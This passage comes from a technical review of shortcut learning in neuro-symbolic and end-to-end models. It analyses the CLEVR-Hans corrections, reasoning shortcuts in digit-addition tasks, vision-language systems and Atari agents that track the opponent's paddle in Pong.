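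The corrected neuro-symbolic models also used ten times the learning rate of the uncorrected ones, and λ was 1,000 on CLEVR-Hans3 but 10 on CLEVR-Hans7. Choosing λ would be hard with only confounded validation images, because the uncorrected model already classifies them almost perfectly.

### "Never use gray"

In a more realistic test, the simulated person gave one instruction for the whole dataset: never use gray. To give this instruction, a person must suspect gray but need not know any of the class rules. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 52.98% to 83.50%, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%.

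These figures imply that average accuracy on classes 2 and 3 fell from about 96.1% before the correction to (3 × 83.26 − 83.50) / 2 ≈ 83.1% after it. With 750 test images per class, the model gained about 229 correct answers in class 1 and lost about 194 in classes 2 and 3 combined. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall benefit as minor but do not discuss this loss.

The loss is surprising because neither of the other two rules mentions gray, so ignoring it should not have hurt accuracy on classes 2 and 3. Gray may have helped the network tell the classes apart. Images of classes 2 and 3 can contain a large cube or a large cylinder, but never both. Without its easiest clue to class 1, the network may rely too heavily on one of these objects and misclassify such images. The "never gray" penalty does not discourage this, whereas the complete feedback also rewarded attention to the right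 attributes. The standard deviation of overall accuracy across the five runs also rose from 3.09 to 6.46 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Accuracy on the confounded split would show whether the penalty had damaged learning in general, but the published results for this experiment cover only the unconfounded split.

A network could also follow the instruction to ignore the "gray" entry and still recognise gray cubes by elimination. Each object has exactly one colour, so a cube is gray whenever its other seven colour entries are all 0. The penalty would not prevent this because it covers only the "gray" entry. The explanation would not show it either, because the formula gives every entry with a value of 0 an attribution of 0. Comparing results across cube colours could reveal it, because the network would still recognise class 1 more reliably when the cube was gray.

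Banning the use of colour would remove the shortcut, but class 3's rule requires a blue sphere and a yellow one. Similarly, the confounder in class 2 is the metal of the small sphere, but the rule requires a small metal cube, so "never use metal" would remove evidence that the class needs. A safer instruction would be "ignore the material of small spheres". The feedback tables can express this because a mark can depend on an object's other attributes, but the person giving feedback has to know exactly where the confounder is.

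### Corrections for ordinary networks

The tools for ordinary networks provide a useful comparison. Delzer and Bender tested five corrections on image tasks, most of which had only 800 training and 200 validation images. A group in these tests is a combination of class and confounder, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. In most tasks, the rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. Four of the methods work as follows:

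- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from every group. It needs group labels for those images.
- Group DRO gives more weight in training to groups with a high error. It needs group labels for all the training and validation images.
- RR-ClArC looks for a direction *v* in the network's internal features *a* that separates images with the confounder from images without it. It then adds the penalty (∇ₐf(a) · v)², where *f* is the part of the network that computes the output from those features. This closely resembles the "never gray" penalty, except that someone first has to find the equivalent of the gray column from labelled examples.
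- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation uses an image generator to change each picture just enough to flip the network's decision. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training set with its old label.

The scores below are the average accuracy over the four groups in each task, with true group labels for the methods that need them:

| Task and confounder | Uncorrected | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | Counterfactuals |
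|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| smiling faces; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| cancer in tissue; colour cast from the hospital | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual examples had the best average in six of the nine tests, though they did not improve results on the cancer images in the third row. The teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. The method therefore relied on a model that had already solved the task, much as the simulated person on CLEVR-Hans already knew the class rules. Deep Feature Reweighting was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender gave it images that the network had already trained on. In most cases, the network already classified these images perfectly,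 so there was little left to learn from them.

The need for group labels is a serious drawback. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer them by clustering the networks' heat maps, but this failed to produce usable labels for four of the nine tests. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 79.8% with the true labels and 68.8% with the inferred ones, which is worse than no correction. A symbol table has an advantage here because a simple lookup can find every image that contains a large gray cube, provided that the vocabulary includes the confounder and perception identifies it correctly.

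Most of these methods would fail on CLEVR-Hans in any case. No training image of class 1 has a large cube of another colour, so Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting would have an empty group. A related method, Just Train Twice, needs no group labels because it gives extra weight to the images a first model got wrong. But the training set has no class 1 images with a large blue cube for it to reweight. *$A^2$* (2026) points out that all such corrections act only after the spurious feature has entered the network's representation.

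Counterfactual examples can fill an empty group, and they are very easy to make with symbols because turning a gray cube blue only requires editing a table, not generating an image. A person could copy the class 1 tables, give each large cube a random colour, keep the labels and retrain the reasoning module. The module could then no longer get around a "never use gray" rule by using the other seven colour entries to identify class 1 by elimination. The edits would not change the blue and yellow spheres of class 3. Stammer and colleagues did not try this, but it seems a better use of the symbols than a penalty on explanations. The person would still have to know that the cube's colour is irrelevant.

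Newer tools give ordinary networks some of the same convenience. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edit images along directions in the features of a large pretrained model, each of which should correspond to one visual property. The teacher makes one decision per direction instead of one per edited image. In one example, a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on the railway track. Correcting for this raised its average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the error.

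The names of the directions were less reliable than the edited images. Software had named one direction "tracks", but the edits showed that it represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. Directions named "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence for the class. A teacher who judged by the names alone could have removed the wrong features.

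### When the concept is wrong

A misleading name is more dangerous in a neuro-symbolic model, because people use the names to correct the model. Suppose a car's perception module reports pedestrians as red lights, and its reasoning module has learned to stop for red lights. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the person correcting it sees no red light in the picture and marks the red-light symbol as irrelevant. The resulting penalty trains the car to ignore the only symbol that responds to pedestrians.

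If people supplied the rules, the penalty has nothing to change because the error lies entirely in perception. Explanations of this kind can reliably show only how the model got from its symbols to its prediction, not whether the symbols match the image.

The CLEVR-Hans model offers a partial check. Slot attention produces a map of the image region each object was inferred from, and Stammer and colleagues designed their method to also accept feedback on these maps. A map centred on a person would show that the red light was false. But Stammer and colleagues assumed nearly perfect perception and did not test this kind of correction on the neuro-symbolic model. The check would also miss a perception module that infers shape from colour, as NS-VQA's did.

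### Teaching a model what its concepts mean

Perception needs its own corrections. The most direct is to label some concepts, so that training penalises a wrong digit even when the sum is right. Another is reconstruction, which needs no labels and requires the model to redraw the image from its concepts. A third is an entropy term that rewards the model for using all the available concepts, which discourages it from giving different digits the same value.

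Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared these remedies on addition with pairs of even digits or pairs of odd digits, where DeepProbLog had learned a clear reasoning shortcut. They also tested Logic Tensor Networks and Semantic Loss, a method that penalises concept probabilities under which the rules are unlikely to hold. The table gives F1 scores for the digits:

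| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| entropy term and labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| all three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Most of the remedies did little by themselves. Combining labels with the entropy term worked very well for two of the three systems, but it required a label for every 4 and 9 in the training set.

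The last row is Andolfi and Giunchiglia's own method. A network *f* turns each image into a vector, and the prototype m_c of a concept *c* is the average vector of its labelled images. The probability that a new image *x* shows concept *c* depends on its distance from each prototype:

P(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − m_c′‖²)

The sum runs over all the competing concepts c′. Training recomputes the prototypes from the labelled images in every round, so each concept stays tied to its examples while the model learns the sums. When the model adjusts its vector for an unlabelled image, nearby prototypes have more influence than distant ones. An image that resembles the labelled 4 is therefore unlikely to be classified as a 3 just because a 3 would also give the right sum.

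The comparison with labels for 4 and 9 isn't quite fair, because the prototypes had an example of each of the ten digits. A better control pretrained an ordinary perception network on the same ten images, with more than 150 altered copies. DeepProbLog then scored 0.55, with large differences between runs, so the prototypes added something beyond the labels. On Kand-Logic, the task with patterns of coloured shapes, the control scored 0.91 and the prototypes 0.94, so the labels accounted for nearly all of the benefit there.

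Prototypes depend on having an example of each concept. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none. Prototypes also depend on images of the same concept forming a cluster, which is easier to achieve for digits than for street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 real driving images from BDD-OIA, but the concept score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. That score is too low to rely on the model's explanations or on feedback about them.

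### More tasks instead of more labels

Extra tasks can also narrow down what the concepts could mean. Training the driving model on both the ordinary rule and the ambulance rule would leave only 4 of the 27 remappings. This requires another rule and images labeled for it, but not concept labels.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this idea with sums. Their basic task, described earlier, uses the digits 0 to 4 and four equations (0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6). It allows two shortcuts. Both read 0 and 1 correctly, but one reads a 2 as a 3 and the other reads it as a 4. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended assignment, which makes the equations 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 logically redundant.

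Takemura and Inoue's system stores the rules as a matrix and links each network output to one logical statement. A combination of *n* statements with truth values wᵢ has the value max(0, Σwᵢ − (n − 1)), so two half-true statements count as false together. This is meant to stop the network from satisfying a rule without committing to an answer. They compared the system with several others, including NeurASP, which gets its training signal from a logic solver. Accuracy on the digits was:

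| System | Four equations (%) | With 0 + 2 = 2 (%) | With all seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The extra equations worked for the first two systems. The matrix method also improved greatly when given the redundant equations, so a task with only one solution can still be hard to learn.

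The other three systems appear to have failed in training rather than learned a reasoning shortcut. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images, and every assignment that fits the equations gets them right, so a system that scores well below 41% has not fitted the equations. DeepProbLog can learn some tasks of this kind. When Takemura and Inoue trained on sums modulo 9, it recognised 89.5% of the digits, compared with 63.5% for the matrix method.

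The rules that Takemura and Inoue print for their system are also stricter than the equations. For a sum of 5, the printed rule accepts only 2 followed by 3, which would reveal both digits. The low score with four equations suggests that the experiment used a looser version. If it didn't, the matrix method had more information than NeurASP, whose rules accept every pair with the right sum.

A further experiment left out all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. NeurASP, DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss recognised none of the 6s, while the matrix method recognised 92.3%. DeepStochLog recognised 97.7%, although it had scored 1% or less on the equations. No system in the study was consistently best, and all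 the tasks used handwritten digits.

### Models that signal their own uncertainty

A model that can't determine a concept could at least indicate its uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues describe two ways to do this. An ensemble trains several networks and combines their predictions, while a diffusion model can generate different concept lists for the same image. Neither needs concept labels, but an ensemble takes several times as much compute to train as a single network.

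With the four equations, an ideal ensemble would contain all three assignments that fit. It would classify 0 and 1 with certainty, but would give a 2 equal chances of being a 2, a 3 or a 4. The person would then know to label 2s, which would also settle the other digits. The ensemble doesn't correct the shortcut by itself, but it means the correction needs much less labelling.

An ensemble helps only if its members learn different solutions, and Takemura and Inoue's results suggest that they may not. The scores of 41.1% are averages over ten training runs, and each of the two unintended assignments would score about 41%. If even one run had learned the intended assignment, the average would have been nearly 6 points higher. An ensemble of those ten networks would have given almost no weight to the correct reading of a 2. If all ten had learned the same wrong reading, the ensemble would have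 given that reading high confidence.

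## Tests on real images, vision-language models and game-playing agents

Most of the evidence on which rules reasoning modules learn comes from images of rendered 3D shapes and handwritten digits. Researchers have also compared neuro-symbolic and end-to-end systems on photographs, with vision-language models and in video games. Many of these comparisons change something other than a confounder, such as the number of objects in a scene, so a system can do well on them and still rely on a shortcut.

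### Questions about photographs

*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) uses four tests to compare two kinds of system. The first, like NS-VQA, translates each question into a program and runs it on a list of objects. The second is a pretrained network, such as VisualBERT or LXMERT, that processes the image and the question together.

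The first test, which exposed a shortcut, used COVR, a dataset of questions about several photographs at once, such as "How many images have 2 bottles?". Zhu and colleagues put each photograph separately among random unrelated ones and asked the same question. They added up the answers to counting questions, and for yes-or-no questions they combined the answers into a "yes" if any of them was "yes". Neither procedure should change the answer to the original question.

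VisualBERT's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 44.6% on counting questions and from 72.1% to 52.5% on yes-or-no questions, where it answered "no" 93% of the time. Some of the photographs in each COVR set are distractors, and the network had apparently learned to answer "no" or 0 when there were many of them. The neuro-symbolic system's accuracy stayed at 49.0% on counting questions and went from 70.9% to 70.8% on yes-or-no questions. It was very unlikely to fail this test, because it lists the objects in each photograph separately and its program counts only the photographs that meet the condition.

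The second test changed words in the question. Replacing "at least" with "less than" reverses the correct answer, but VisualBERT mostly gave the same answer as before, and its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 21.1%. The neuro-symbolic system's accuracy fell less, from 75.1% to 52.3%, but 52% is close to guessing, so this system couldn't handle the new phrase either. Most of the problem was in the translation, since accuracy reached only 64.0% even with a correct list of objects. The translator improved quickly when Zhu and colleagues added up to five examples of a new phrase to its training data, while VisualBERT improved much less.

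A third test left some question types out of training. On one of these, VisualBERT scored 0%, and so did the neuro-symbolic system with COVR's original program language. That language had a separate operation for choosing between two names, which the translator could not produce without having seen it in training. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the language's 33 operations with 17 reusable ones, the neuro-symbolic system's score rose to 24.9%, so the choice of operations mattered as well as the use of programs.

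In the last test, systems trained on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, answered questions from another collection, VQA. LXMERT scored 78.7% on VQA's open-ended questions, compared with 90.0% when trained on VQA itself. The neuro-symbolic system scored 60.1% on GQA and only 8.3% on VQA. About 80% of its programs for VQA referred to an object missing from the list, compared with about 5% on GQA. For example, a program might search for a "mattress" when perception had recorded a "bed".

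This last failure comes from using a fixed vocabulary, not from confounding. It doesn't arise in CLEVR, because the questions and the object lists there always use the same words.

### Super-CLEVR: vehicles with skewed colours

In *Super-CLEVR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) replaced CLEVR's solids with 21 vehicle models. They separately varied the objects' appearance, the amount of redundant detail in the questions, how common each concept is, and which colours go with which vehicles, but only the last variation tests confounding.

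Li and colleagues report an average loss for each system across all pairs of training and test sets. For changes in the link between colour and vehicle, this loss is 11.44% for NS-VQA and 9.45% for mDETR, a pretrained end-to-end network, so NS-VQA looks less robust. However, the average includes systems that trained on random colours and were tested on skewed ones. Those systems had no colour shortcut to learn. The systems that trained on skewed colours give a different picture:

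| System | Skewed colours (%) | Random colours (%) | Confounding gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 60.57 | 57.00 | 3.57 |
| mDETR | 82.45 | 77.03 | 5.42 |
| NS-CL | 87.18 | 82.52 | 4.66 |
| NS-VQA | 89.99 | 90.11 | −0.12 |
| NS-VQA with probabilities | 94.53 | 94.02 | 0.51 |

In this version, each vehicle model had its own colour distribution. A second version, in which whole categories such as cars or buses had their own distributions, gave similar gaps. The last row shows Li and colleagues' own system, which keeps the probabilities from perception and chooses the most likely answer overall.

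NS-CL also uses symbols, but its gap is close to mDETR's. Unlike NS-VQA, it learns without attribute labels, so the labels may explain more of NS-VQA's result than the symbols do. Labels did not prevent NS-VQA from failing on CLEVR-CoGenT, but some combinations of colour and shape never occurred in that dataset's training data. If most combinations occurred at least occasionally in Super-CLEVR, the labels would have included counterexamples to the correlation.

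NS-VQA's large average loss comes almost entirely from the opposite direction, where it was trained on random colours and fell from 92.80% to 78.74% on skewed ones. Textures may be the reason, because on the skewed images all five systems scored within a point of their scores when moved from plain vehicles to textured ones (79.71% for NS-VQA). The skewed images may therefore have had textures too. If so, the random-colour images in the table were slightly easier, and some of the true gaps may be about a point larger.

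The other changes mainly tested perception and language. When systems trained on easy images were tested on images with textures and differently coloured parts, NS-VQA fell from 95.19% to 73.11% and mDETR from 93.36% to 79.71%. When some concepts were common in the training data and others rare, NS-VQA scored 92.48% on the common ones and 75.32% on the rare ones, while mDETR fell further, from 87.46% to 60.94%.

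### Vision-language models with supplied rules

Newer systems often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, as the perception module. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) compared several ways of using one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when the rule is known. The tasks were to add two handwritten numbers, compute the XOR of a row of binary digits, and check whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

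One approach fine-tuned the model to answer directly from the image and a description of the rule. The other three divided the work. Prism has the vision-language model describe the image and a language model apply the rule. ViperGPT has a language model write a program that calls other vision models. VLC, Chen and colleagues' own system, asks the vision-language model only for the digits or objects and computes the answer with a logic circuit built from the rule. Each cell below gives accuracy with three digits or objects, then with seven (for addition, these are the digits in each number):

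| System | Addition (%) | XOR (%) | Same shape, same colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned model | 79.65 / 1.35 | 99.83 / 51.95 | 99.97 / 57.76 |
| Prism | 50.22 / 30.69 | 51.06 / 50.53 | 58.30 / 56.35 |
| ViperGPT | 19.71 / 0.04 | 85.66 / 42.74 | 96.56 / 84.70 |
| VLC | 54.62 / 52.06 | 97.37 / 60.31 | 95.97 / 92.21 |

The model was fine-tuned only on the smaller problems. Three binary digits have eight combinations, so the model could fit the XOR labels without learning a rule that extends to seven digits. Prism and ViperGPT were inconsistent because their results depended on the models they called. For instance, ViperGPT's object detector could find coloured shapes but not the digits in the addition images.

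These experiments vary the number of objects and do not test confounding. VLC receives a correct circuit for each number, so its reasoning module cannot learn a wrong rule, and its errors come from perception. In the XOR task with seven digits, the vision-language model identified the whole row correctly only 48.76% of the time. Fine-tuning it to name the digits in three-digit images raised this to 74.90%, and VLC's accuracy rose from 60.31% to 83.77%. Training the model on concepts therefore generalised better than training it on answers, although concept labels also contain more information.

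Fine-tuning did not fail in every case. Another fine-tuned model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 97.67% on the shape and colour task with seven objects, about the same as VLC's 97.97%. On XOR with seven digits, it still scored only 53.57%, compared with 87.43% for VLC.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to confounding. It used SDD-OIA, the rendered driving scenes described earlier, and tested models on combinations of safe actions held out of training. The fine-tuned model lost much of its accuracy. VLC did best after its vision-language model was fine-tuned on the concepts, but that model still identified all 21 concepts correctly in only 37.33% of ordinary test scenes and 31.92% of the held-out ones.

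VLC also depends on someone writing the rules in logical form. When Chen and colleagues had a 7B language model write them from descriptions in words, its valid formulas agreed with the true XOR rule on 80% of inputs, but with the shape and colour rule on only 45.31%. These are small models by current standards. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these results don't show how weak they are at arithmetic and logic. Even a model that was better at applying a stated rule would not necessarily solve the CLEVR-Hans problem, because the rule isn't stated there.

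### A multimodal model that proposes the rules

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, tested ILP-CoT, a system that has to find the rules itself. It first prompts a multimodal model for facts about each image and for some plausible rules, then keeps only the structure of those rules. If the model outputs the rule "dogs are blue", for example, ILP-CoT keeps "? are ?", and Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, fills in the blanks from the facts.

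This division of labour makes sense because the model's proposals were poor. On CLEVR-Hans scenes, at least 98% of its rule proposals contained errors. Its lists of facts often omitted facts the rule needed, and even more often included redundant ones.

Peng and colleagues changed the CLEVR-Hans protocol considerably. They sampled 300 of the 3,000 training images in each class, divided them into groups of five and induced a rule from each group. The most frequent of the 60 rules became the rule for the class. At test time, the multimodal model compared each image with the three class rules and chose a class.

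| Method | Confounded split (%) | Unconfounded split (%) | Confounding gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, direct prediction | 54.76 | 51.60 | 3.16 |
| Qwen-7B, step-by-step prompts without Metagol | 34.44 | 35.85 | −1.41 |
| ILP-CoT with Qwen-7B | 88.37 | 81.85 | 6.52 |

ILP-CoT was less accurate than NEUMANN but did well for a system with no additional training, and its gap is much smaller than that of the 2021 neuro-symbolic model. However, the changed protocol makes the gap hard to interpret. Voting across 60 groups can remove random perception errors but not the confounder, because the large cube is gray in every class 1 image in every group. Whether the final rule includes gray depends partly on whether the proposed structure allows another condition.

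The way the system classifies test images could also hide a shortcut. Suppose the learned rule for class 1 is "a large gray cube and a large cylinder". An image with a large blue cube and a large cylinder breaks that rule, but may still fit it better than it fits the rules for the other two classes. The multimodal model could then correctly choose class 1 despite the shortcut in the rule. A yes-or-no test of each rule would be stricter, and reading the learned rules would be better still.

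### Pong: following the opponent instead of the ball

A game-playing agent learns by trial and error which actions raise its score, so objects that move together can confound it. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent's paddle. The game makes the opponent follow the ball with a short delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore do well by keeping level with the opponent and largely ignoring the ball.

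Delfosse and colleagues discovered this confounder, which nobody had planted or known about, with their own agents, called SCoBots. A SCoBot first lists the objects in the game with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions then compute relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. A small neural network learns to choose an action from these values, and the researchers convert the network into a decision tree that people can read. In Pong, the tree chose actions from the vertical distance between the two paddles.

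An ordinary convolutional agent had the same problem, but its importance maps did not reveal it. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that played properly. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the convolutional agent and the uncorrected SCoBots fell to about the level of random play.

The symbols therefore did not prevent the shortcut. The vocabulary included the opponent's position, as it included gray in CLEVR-Hans, and the agent learned to use it. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's position was a more reliable signal than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. The symbols did make the shortcut visible, and this is better evidence of that benefit than the CLEVR-Hans corrections, in which the simulated person already knew the answer.

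Delfosse and colleagues repaired the agent by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new SCoBots could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. They no longer know the opponent's position, which a good player might use to aim, but they can still win by hitting the ball at steep angles that are hard to return.

Removing only the distance between the paddles would preserve that information, but might not remove the shortcut, because a neural network can recompute the distance from the two positions. In the same study, removing all the ready-made relations noticeably hurt the neural agents in only one of nine games. Another option is to change the reward, since agents that earned extra points for staying level with the ball did not come to depend on the opponent.

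### Simplified games

Hiding the opponent is a severe test, because it also takes information away from an agent that uses the opponent's position legitimately. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, describe a set of modified Atari games that includes a better one. In this version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so every object stays visible and only the correlation breaks. They tested convolutional agents and small groups of people, all of whom had practised on the original games:

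| Change to the game | Agent: original / changed | Agent trained on the changed game | People: original / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 / −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 / −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars have the same colour | 31.4 / 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 / 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 2,312 / 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 / 6,149 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 / 0 | 0 | 2,344 / 12,200 |

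The Pong row is good evidence of a shortcut. The original agent went from winning easily to losing badly, although the changed game is no harder. An agent trained on the changed game did well, and people's scores hardly moved. A new maze instead tests whether the agent had memorised a route. In Kangaroo, agents usually score by punching monkeys, and the change removes the monkeys. An agent trained directly on the changed game also scored 0, so the drop doesn't show that the original agent had learned a shortcut.

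The list of modified games has since grown to more than 224 variations. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agent on about 30 of these variations, covering 17 games. All of the agents did worse than on the original games. SCoBots' performance dropped the least, by about 20%, so object-level concepts seem to help but not to make an agent robust.

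Some of that advantage may come from what people removed from the vocabulary. The corrected SCoBots received no colour values in any of their nine original games and no information about the opponent in Pong. If Blüml and colleagues tested these versions, a change of colour could not have affected them, and the Pong shortcut had already been removed. An average over many kinds of change can't separate these effects. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a set of editable Atari-style games, similarly criticises earlier robustness research for not isolating which assumptions an agent has learned.

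Symbols can also help with changes that don't involve a confounder. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) trained agents on recordings of Seaquest, a submarine game, with at most one or two objects of each type, then tested them with more. The purely neural agents averaged below 200 points in both cases. Rules about individual objects, by contrast, extend naturally to larger scenes.

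The form of the symbols can matter more than whether an agent has them. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 13 Atari games with object lists read directly from the game's memory, so perception errors played almost no part. One transformer received each object's position on the screen. Another received its position relative to a chosen object, usually the player:

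relative position of object *i* = pᵢ − p_player

The agent with screen positions scored 0.54, on a scale where 1 is roughly human performance. An agent that used only pixels scored 0.69, and the agent with relative positions scored 1.10. On the HackAtari variations, the agent with screen positions lost 30% of its score, while the agent with relative positions lost 4%.

Relative positions stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so the agent doesn't have to learn the same response separately for every part of the screen. Like the earlier proof about backgrounds, this guarantee covers only one kind of change. If the agent's paddle in Pong is at height 60, the ball at 80 and the opponent at 79, the relative heights are 20 and 19. Both values are still in the input and nearly equal, so the agent can follow either the ball or the opponent.
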